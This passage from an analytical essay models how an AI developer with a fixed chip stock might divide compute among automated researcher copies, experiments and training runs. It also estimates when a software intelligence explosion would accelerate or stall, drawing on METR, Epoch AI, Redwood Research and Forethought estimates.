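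The developer could look for such ideas by also testing each idea at a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of full scale, which adds only 11% to the compute used in the first stage. The results would show whether a new method's advantage grows with scale, but extrapolating that growth is still risky. Suppose the old method has a scaling exponent of 0.15, the new one appears to have one of 0.18, and the two perform equally well at a thousandth of full scale. The new method should then have an efficiency multiplier of 4 at full scale. The multiplier is 2.5 if the new method's true exponent is 0.17, and 6.3 if it is 0.19.

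A small model that can't solve any of its RL tasks can't show whether a new RL method would help a larger one. And methods that each work in a separate small test may add little to one another, as the MIT team found when it reverted several parts of a transformer at once.

Larger tests take time as well as compute. A test at a tenth of full scale takes ten days on the whole example stock of chips. To a researcher working at ten times human speed, that would be like waiting 100 days. The researcher could plan other work in the meantime, but would have to wait for the result before using it to choose the next experiment.

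*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the disagreement among experts is too wide to leave unresolved. One possible experiment would adapt METR's randomised trial by giving participants different amounts of compute as well as different AI models. This would directly measure how far better AI models make up for less compute. But an eight-hour trial would measure this only for small tasks, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on what happens when experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models.

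## Dividing the chips among researchers, experiments and training

Human researchers need few chips beyond those that test their ideas, but automated researchers have to run on the same stock of chips as the experiments. The more chips a developer uses to run them, the fewer it has left to test ideas and train the next model.

### A million copies

Suppose the example developer gives its whole stock to inference. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation in inference than in training, so 10% is a fairer assumption here than 40%. If the model uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token, the count is:

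- 100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.1 = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- 2 FLOP × 10¹¹ parameters = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
- 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP × 50 tokens a second = 10¹³ FLOP/s per copy
- 10¹⁹ / 10¹³ = 1 million copies

That is ten copies per chip, each running day and night. Epoch AI assumes that renting an H100 in the cloud costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, so a copy costs 15 to 30 cents an hour.

The number of copies the stock can run falls in proportion to the model's size. If Opus 4 has 450 billion active parameters, as Nesov guesses, the stock could run about 220,000 copies of it. (The earlier figure of 4.4 million for that model assumed 40% utilisation and only 10 tokens a second.) Under the Chinchilla rule, the hundred-day run would produce a dense model with 1.7 trillion parameters, and the stock could run only 59,000 copies of it. A mixture-of-experts design would avoid much of this reduction.

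Long contexts also reduce the number of copies, because each copy has to store information about all the text it is working with. Suppose this takes 100 kilobytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens then takes 10 gigabytes, and a million copies need 10 petabytes, half the memory of the whole stock. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. To write each new token, a chip has to reread everything stored for that copy, which at 50 tokens a second means reading 500 gigabytes a second. Ten copies per chip would need 5 × 10¹² bytes a second, but the example chip can read only 4 × 10¹². That lowers the maximum to 800,000 copies, without counting the bandwidth needed to read the model's parameters. With contexts of a million tokens, the maximum is 80,000.

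A million copies of a model would accomplish less than a million independent researchers. The copies have the same parameters and training, so they tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. Giving the copies different instructions and reading material would help, but nobody has measured how much.

### What agent labour costs

A copy that costs 30 cents an hour is far cheaper per hour than a junior AI researcher, whose time METR values at $150 an hour. But hourly cost is a poor guide to the cost of a research result. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing the cost of results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is a better buy than the human only below that budget.

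METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, which together cut the training time by 9.8%, took them about 140 hours. METR also asked a language model to judge the effort behind other records, and settled on roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, for tokens and chip time combined, to improve on the March 2026 record.

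GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that held up when retested, so their expenditure horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

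The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of a 1% improvement made by a person. At $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. METR tested agents working without people, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the July figures are probably too low for current ones.

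Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two contestants, who set 25 records between them, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, or about $300 a record, compared with $3,600 for the 24 hours of work that an average record took. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR attributes part of the difference to its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, so they probably wasted many experiments. But it doubts that cheaper runs would have changed the horizons much, because the agents' progress levelled off.

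METR explains the levelling-off with what it calls an apple-picking model. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it finds most of them quickly, and further spending adds little. Running the same agent twice therefore doesn't double the gain, and the example developer's last 900,000 copies could add far less than its first 100,000.

### The best split between researchers and experiments

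Leave training aside for now, and let s be the share of chips that run researchers. If labour is proportional to s and experiment compute to 1 − s, progress on Greenblatt's exponents is proportional to

s^0.55 × (1 − s)^0.45

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives 0.55/s = 0.45/(1 − s), so s = 0.55. The developer should run researchers on 55,000 chips and experiments on 45,000. Kwa guesses that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double overall progress, which also implies an exponent of about 0.55 for labour.

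Progress doesn't depend much on hitting this optimum exactly. A developer that put only 25% of its chips into researchers would still progress 82% as fast as one that put in 55%. The best share doesn't depend on how many copies each chip can run, so it stays at 55% even if better software cuts the compute needed for inference to a tenth.

The best share falls if copies duplicate one another's work. If useful labour grows with the square root of the number of copies, so that a million copies are worth only a thousand independent researchers, the exponent on s drops from 0.55 to 0.275. The best share is then 0.275/(0.275 + 0.45), or 38%.

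The split changes far more if labour and experiments are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of σ and equal weights, the best ratio of researcher chips to experiment chips is

s/(1 − s) = (l/k)^(σ − 1)

Here l is the labour the whole stock could supply, as a multiple of the developer's present labour, and k is the experiment compute it could supply, as a multiple of present experiment compute. Suppose the developer now has 1,000 human researchers and uses half its chips for experiments. If each copy is as good as a person, l is 1,000 and k is 2. The table compares the best split with a fixed share of 55%, and gives speeds as multiples of the present pace. It ignores the human staff and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

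| Elasticity | Best share for researchers | Copies | Speed at the best share | Speed at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 43,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 220,000 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's exponents) | 55% | 550,000 | 31 | 31 |
| 2.58 | almost 100% | 1 million | 320 | 180 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a developer that followed the 55% rule would progress half as fast as it could. More efficient inference would also lower the best share instead of leaving it unchanged. If each chip could run ten times as many copies, the best share would fall from 4% to 1.4%, though the number of copies would rise to about 140,000.

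A developer that didn't know the elasticity could hedge by running researchers on 22% of its chips, which would give it at least three-quarters of the best possible speed in each of the first three cases. It would do badly only if labour were a very good substitute for experiments.

The higher speeds in the table are doubtful. At the 55% split, the remaining chips can complete 4.5 tests a day at a thousandth of full scale, which gives each of the 550,000 researchers about one test every 330 years. The developer would go from 50 experiment chips per researcher to one for every 12 researchers. No company has worked anywhere near that ratio, so exponents guessed from present practice are a weak guide to the results.

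### When to start the next training run

Research is worth little until the developer trains a model with the new methods. A training run takes chips from both researchers and experiments, and in these equations, halving both inputs halves the speed of progress. The ratio of researchers' chips to experiments' chips stays the same. With Greenblatt's exponents, a run that uses half the chips leaves 27.5% of the total for researchers and 22.5% for experiments.

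The training run also commits the developer to most of its current methods, though it can still change the mix of text halfway through or apply new RL methods to the finished base model.

Suppose efficiency doubles every four months, and the developer wants the best model possible in a year. All its chips together can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a month. If the developer waits t months, then trains on every chip until the end of the year, the model's effective compute, relative to today's methods, is (12 − t) × 2^(t/4) × 10²⁶ FLOP.

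| Start | Length of run | Efficiency multiplier at the start | Effective compute (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 months | 1 | 12 |
| Month 4 | 8 months | 2 | 16 |
| Month 6 | 6 months | 2.8 | 17 |
| Month 8 | 4 months | 4 | 16 |
| Month 10 | 2 months | 5.7 | 11 |

The best length for a training run is the doubling time divided by ln 2, which is 5.8 months here. A longer run loses more from using old methods than it gains from extra training, while a shorter run loses more from reduced training than it gains from newer methods.

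Research done before training one model also helps with later models. Methods improve only while chips are free for research, so a developer that starts training in month 8 gets two more months of research than one that starts in month 6. Its model is 6% worse in effective compute, but its methods are 41% better at the end of the year. For a developer that plans to train more than one model, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on how long to train.

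*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which puts the limit on the length of a training run at 9.6 months. At Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year, the limit is 5.2 months. If a developer's chip supply also triples each year, the limit at 3.5-fold progress falls from 9.6 months to 5.1, because a later run can use more chips as well as better algorithms. So a developer whose chip supply stops growing should, if anything, train for longer than before.

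In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman considered three to six months reasonable for companies still adding chips. Edelman gave the same argument for waiting, and added that companies can't start fine-tuning a model or building products on it until pretraining ends. Companies also commonly train on only part of a cluster. xAI used about 80,000 of the 100,000 to 200,000 chips in its cluster to train Grok 3.

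A developer with a fixed stock of chips has good reason to train on all of them at once. A run that takes four months on the whole stock takes eight on half of it. Either way, the developer gives up four months' worth of research, which is one doubling in this example. But the run on the whole stock finishes four months earlier, and if the new model is better at research, the developer can use it during those months. In practice the advantage is smaller, because large runs lose some efficiency to communication between chips, and human staff can do little testing during the run.

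### More copies or better copies

According to the Chinchilla fit, a developer can halve a model's size without raising its loss by training it on 2.4 times as much text, which takes 21% more compute. The hundred-day run would take 21 days longer, but the same chips could then run twice as many copies of the model.

If the developer runs researchers on 55% of its stock, the smaller model does the same work on half those chips and frees 27.5% of the stock. The freed chips make up for the 21 days of extra training in about 11 weeks. Halving the model's size again would add 167 days of training and free only another 14% of the stock. Making up for that training would take more than three years, and the developer would replace the model long before then.

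At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers use only 4% of the chips, so even the first halving of the model's size takes well over two years to save as much compute as the extra training uses. The developer could also run short of text, since the half-size model would need about 82 trillion tokens.

A developer can instead let each copy think for longer to improve its work. With 55% of its chips running researchers, the developer generates about 500 billion tokens for every test at a thousandth of full scale. The copies could use these tokens to check the code for each test, compare the test with earlier results and debate which idea to test next. Proposing millions of experiments would be pointless, because the other chips could never run them.

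But more thinking brings diminishing returns. In METR's trials, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the newer models' speed-up, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 helped about as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000.

In METR's trials, GPT-5 stayed stuck even with extra copies or longer thinking, but GPT-5.5 made progress with the same budget. This is the best argument for using chips to train a successor. Once a model has found the improvements it can, the developer gains more from training a better one than from running more copies. When to start training should therefore depend partly on how quickly the current model is running out of improvements to find.

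### How developers have divided their compute

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of figures shown to investors to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, so about a quarter of this spending went to serving customers. The figures include projections for the last three months of the year and probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

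OpenAI spent only about a tenth of the $5 billion on the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. If it had used all its chips for those runs, they would have taken less than a month. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models.

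These are shares of spending. Chips are less busy during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between tests, so final runs probably had a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Even so, the split is far from one in which a company spends most of the year on final runs and does few experiments.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because scaling up post-training would have taken time, and OpenAI didn't want to fall behind its competitors. But OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

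Customers also took a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. By the end of that year it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The example stock, whose chips are about as fast as H100s, matches what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The calculation that yielded a million copies for the example stock would yield about 17 million for OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

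Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that an estimated less than a third of this went to serving customers. The total is rising quickly, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

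None of these figures separates the chips that run AI models working as researchers from those that run experiments, so outsiders can't tell how close any company is to the splits calculated above.

The share of chips serving customers limits how much a company could gain by moving all its chips to research and development. At OpenAI's 2025 split, compute for research and development would double. At Anthropic's split in early 2026, it would grow by less than 50%. If labour and experiments both grew by the same factor as compute, software progress would speed up by that factor too, but the company could make this change only once.

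A company that stopped serving customers would also lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Unless investors or a government covered the rent, the company could soon lose some of the chips it was trying to redirect.

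## When software progress on fixed chips speeds up or dies out

An automated researcher is software, so a developer that finds a better method can get more researchers, or better ones, from the same chips. Those researchers then look for the next method. But as the easy ideas run out, each further gain takes more work. If research capacity grows faster than the work required, progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If it grows more slowly, progress dies out.

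Economists compare the two effects using a number called the returns to research, or r. It is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produced it. As Epoch AI expresses it, r is 1 if doubling all the research effort to date doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

### Where the threshold lies

Let S be software efficiency, with today's value set to 1, and let E be research effort. A standard equation is

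growth rate of S = k × E × S^(−1/r)

The constant k sets the starting pace, and the last factor reflects how ideas get harder to find as software improves. The growth rate stays constant only if E grows in proportion to S^(1/r). Efficiency then doubles r times for each doubling of effort, as in the definition.

Now suppose that automated researchers do all the research, and that software twice as good supplies twice the effort. Setting E equal to S gives

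growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and if r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 years | about 130,000 years |
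| 1 | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

For comparison, twelve orders of magnitude take 12 years at a steady growth rate of tenfold a year and 25 years at threefold. If r is 1.5, the later doublings take almost no time, and S becomes infinite after 19.4 months. No real machine can do that, so the equation must fail before then.

The time needed to reach a trillionfold gain differs by ten years between r = 1 and r = 1.2. No existing estimate of r is nearly precise enough to distinguish the two values.

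### Why fixed chips raise the bar

Setting E equal to S assumes that everything research needs grows along with the software. Labour might, but the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. With Greenblatt's exponents and fixed experiment compute, effort grows only as S^0.55, and the growth rate becomes k × S^(0.55 − 1/r). Progress then speeds up only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If r is 1.5, which was enough for an explosion when E equalled S, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last.

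Better software may also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would lower the threshold again. If doubling S let the developer run twice as many equally informative tests, effort would grow in proportion to S and the threshold would return to 1. If doubling S allowed only about 1.4 times as many tests, which is half the gain on a logarithmic scale, the threshold would be about 1.3. Better software does not reduce the compute needed for tests that have to be a tenth the size of the next training run.

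Labour need not grow at the same rate as S either. Suppose it grows as S^λ, where λ is 2 if doubling efficiency makes the automated researchers four times as productive in total. The condition for acceleration is then

r × 0.55 × λ > 1

and with λ at 2, an r of just over 0.9 is enough.

None of this holds if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, because extra labour can then at most double effort. Once effort is near that limit, progress slows however high r is.

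A developer that can buy chips can also draw on other feedback loops. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with a technological loop, in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

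An example with two sectors shows why the feedback loops add up. Suppose effort is proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency, and r is 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware. If effort grows by 10%, software improves by 7% and hardware by 4%, which together raise effort by about 11%. Growth therefore speeds up, although improvements in either sector alone would not be enough to make it do so.

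In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth, or a singularity, within six years. This holds despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advances fast enough. But the six-year figure is no guide to the prospects of a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because that developer can't benefit from better hardware or use its revenue to buy more.

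### Putting a number on r

To estimate r, researchers need a growth rate for software and one for research effort, and both are hard to measure. Suppose that a company's research staff doubles every year and its experiment compute triples. On Greenblatt's exponents, effort grows by a factor of 2^0.55 × 3^0.45, or 2.4 a year. The value of r then depends on how fast efficiency has been rising:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | r if a quarter of the growth rate came from larger runs |
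|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 4.5 | 3.4 |

These rows cover Epoch AI's 80% interval for software progress. For r to reach 1.8 in this example, efficiency must have grown about fivefold a year, or about eightfold if a quarter of the growth rate came from enlarging training runs. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold is above both thresholds, while the threefold rate used in earlier work is below both.

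In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used estimates from several kinds of software. For image recognition, each doubling of research effort came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They concluded that feedback between AI systems and AI research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, though published estimates range from below to above one doubling of efficiency per doubling of effort.

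They also warned that some of those estimates assumed too slow a rate of software progress, about threefold a year. Epoch AI agrees. Using tenfold instead would multiply r by 2.1, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor. This is less than the several-fold increase Epoch AI expects. Epoch AI is also unsure how fast software improved before post-training became so important. If the tenfold rate is recent, dividing it by the growth of research effort over an earlier period gives a meaningless result.

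Epoch AI also criticizes existing models for attributing all software progress to research effort, either alone or together with experiment compute. Because none of the models counts the growth of training runs as a separate cause, they attribute gains from larger training runs to research. Davidson thinks the effect on r is small, but even a reduction of a quarter, as in Davidson's example, would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

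Spending on data belongs in the calculation too. If Beren Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, then the billions that companies pay for expert-written examples and practice tasks are a research input that has grown very fast. An estimate that counts only staff and chips overstates how productive each researcher was and therefore overestimates r.

### How a ceiling bends the curve

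If there is a limit to how much software can improve, r can't stay above the threshold forever. As software approaches that limit, fewer improvements remain and each takes more effort to find, so any explosion will eventually slow down.

Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude software gains, reaching zero at the ceiling, twelve orders of magnitude away. Suppose also that effort grows in proportion to S and that efficiency is rising eightfold a year at the start. Progress speeds up for the first four orders of magnitude, by which time r has dropped to 1 and software is improving 5.7 times as fast as at the start. It then slows, and after seven orders of magnitude it is back to its original pace. The first seven orders take just under three years, the eighth takes almost three more years, and the remaining four are practically out of reach.

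If r starts at 1.2 instead, the peak comes after two orders of magnitude and is only 1.5 times the original pace. So a high ceiling doesn't speed up progress much unless r starts well above 1. The straight-line decline in r is only an assumption. If the ceiling had no effect until software was close to it, the explosion could be much larger.

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulations for Forethought vary three things at once. The first is how much faster software improves as soon as AI has fully automated the research, which they assume is 2 to 32 times. The second is r at that moment, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. They had already adjusted this r for fixed experiment compute, so its threshold is 1 rather than 1.8. The third is the ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

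They estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of new chips. Redwood Research estimates that pace at about fifteenfold a year in effective compute, so three years equal 3.5 orders of magnitude and ten years equal almost 12, which is more than many of the assumed ceilings allow.

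The reliability of the percentages depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If every value of r in its range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, r exceeds 1 in 58% of the simulations, regardless of the other assumptions. The range for the ceiling comes from interviews in which people guessed how far software could improve on the brain, and others then reviewed the results. In a forum discussion of the paper, Forethought conceded that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulations allow, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

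### Waiting for the next model

In the equations so far, every software improvement immediately makes the researchers more productive. This is true of some improvements, such as faster inference code, which lets the developer run more copies of a model the same day. But a better pretraining method helps only after the developer has trained a new model with it.

With r again at 1.5, no ceiling, and a starting pace that would double S in four months, S reaches 187 after 16 months if there is no delay. Suppose instead that each new model takes four months to train, using the methods known when its run began, and that the researchers improve only when a new model is ready. Then S is about 7 after 16 months and takes three years to reach 260.

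Progress still speeds up in the delayed version, because each generation of researchers achieves more in its four months than the one before. But after a year and a half, when the explosion would have been complete without the delay, it has barely begun. Progress would be slower still if the calculation included the chips that training takes away from research.

A developer in this position would shorten its runs. If its methods became four times as efficient, it could train for 50 days instead of 100 and still double the effective compute of its next model. Each model would be somewhat worse than a longer run would have produced, but the developer could use it sooner. Runs can't shrink indefinitely, because the developer has to test each model before trusting it with the research, and some RL tasks take hours or days however good the software is.

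### What the evidence from Anthropic changes

Several forecasters have revised their views because METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports a large change of view on whether AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and a smaller change on whether progress will accelerate once that happens, even with compute held fixed.

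Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages that roughly match the terms of the condition r × 0.55 × λ > 1. In the first stage, which corresponds to λ, more capable models supply more research labour. A moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in labour, so Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than it once seemed.

The second stage, from labour to total research effort, corresponds to the 0.55. Economists who expect severe bottlenecks would have predicted that extra labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Davidson argues that a doubling in pace rules out such views. Progress could still depend on ever-larger training runs, or a shortage of experiments could begin to slow it later, which is the kind of bottleneck Davidson always considered more plausible.

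Even the narrower claim requires that Anthropic's compute did not start growing faster when its labour did. METR established this only for training compute. If Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments also grew faster, the doubling came from labour and compute together and does not rule out the severe bottleneck.

The last stage runs from research effort to better models and corresponds to r. Some of the recent speed-up came because progress was easier than before, as when developers began large-scale RL. Davidson takes this as slight evidence for a higher r, and adds that anyone who doubts AI's part in the speed-up should raise their estimate for this stage by more, since something must have caused it. This gives the speed-up too much weight as evidence for a higher r, because a developer can adopt RL for reasoning only once, and doing so is little evidence of how hard the next idea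 will be to find.

Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way", but cites estimates that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without one. At that pace, software that had been doubling every four months would improve by a factor of 64 to 512 in a year.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, is more confident, and its timelines have shortened all year. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The following update shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

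Then, on November 10, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* made a much larger change. Every author now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Before the update, even the most bullish author gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That would put the two milestones at most a year apart, so they must expect very fast progress after automation.

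The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. People still directed that research, so the estimate supports an early date for automation better than it supports the predictions about what follows. The forecast is also for companies that keep adding chips, so a developer with a fixed stock could reach full automation later than 2027, or reach it by then and then progress more slowly.

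### The case for an early stall

Epoch AI leans against an explosion because it expects strong compute bottlenecks. An explosion on fixed chips would need either many new methods that help at the developer's present scale, or a few that help enormously. Epoch AI argues that if such methods were easy to find, someone would probably have found them already. This argument is somewhat persuasive for methods that would have worked on the machines of five years ago, but much less so for methods that help only in runs as large as developers have just reached.

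Epoch AI gives about a 15% chance to roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Redwood Research's median estimate is about six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can. Different views about r could explain this gap, but the starting pace matters just as much. With no ceiling or delay, software gains five orders of magnitude in a year if r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes two and a half months, or if r is 1 and every doubling takes 22 days.

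Data might run short before compute does, since developers can replace ordinary web text with experts' worked solutions only once.

But the compute argument is also weakest for progress through data. Building better practice tasks doesn't obviously require a larger training run, and Epoch AI concedes that better RL environments might be enough by themselves for an explosion. AI research suits this approach unusually well, since a developer can score an attempt to speed up a training program by running it. Scoring does take compute, and a great deal of it for the largest training methods.

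### What an order of magnitude buys

Six orders of magnitude of effective compute is hard to picture, and S in the equations is useful only if it translates into research. Redwood Research proposes that once AI has reached the level of top human researchers, each tenfold gain in effective compute provides three times as many copies, each working 1.25 times as fast and more capable by about 1.2 standard deviations of the spread of ability within a profession.

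Suppose that at full automation a company can run 20,000 copies of its AI at 50 times human speed, the equivalent of a million researchers. The factor of 50 includes faster thinking, working around the clock and better coordination. On Redwood Research's rounded figures, six more orders of magnitude of software progress would give the company 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, the equivalent of four billion people. Each copy would be about six standard deviations better than the best human researcher. For comparison, the best person in a profession of two million is about five standard deviations above the median.

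The conversion also affects λ. Each tenfold gain in S gives three times as many copies running at 1.25 times the speed, or 3.75 times the labour. For labour to grow in proportion to S, as the simplest equation requires, the improvement in quality has to be worth another factor of 2.7. If quality were worth nothing, λ would be 0.57, and a developer with fixed experiment compute would need an r above 3.

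The estimate of how much quality improves is the weakest part of the conversion. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and 1.4 higher on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate study. The difference in effective compute between the two models, 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, is itself a guess. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each gained about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, and each step may have taken ten times as much reinforcement learning compute.

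Other comparisons suggest much larger gains. Redwood Research estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude from the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, and 2 to 6 from the correlation between brain size and IQ. Across these methods, six orders of magnitude could be worth 6 to 36 standard deviations.

Standard deviations may be the wrong unit for abilities beyond the human range, where there are no people to compare with. Redwood Research also considers a scale based on rank, on which each order of magnitude improves a model's position among professionals twentyfold. Going from the 1,000th-best engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement on this scale. A model already ranked first is compared to the best person on several imaginary Earths. Redwood Research thinks progress would be slower than standard deviations predict around the level of the best people,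 and faster than ranks predict above that level. In Go, the best program that anyone could now train with 10²⁵ FLOP would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths.

Greater ability also matters more in some kinds of work than in others. The best scientists at AI companies get far more from a given amount of compute than the median ones do, so returns to ability are still high at the top of the human range. But those returns must eventually fall in some parts of the job. For example, once a researcher always picks the idea that works, greater ability can't reduce the number of failed tests any further.
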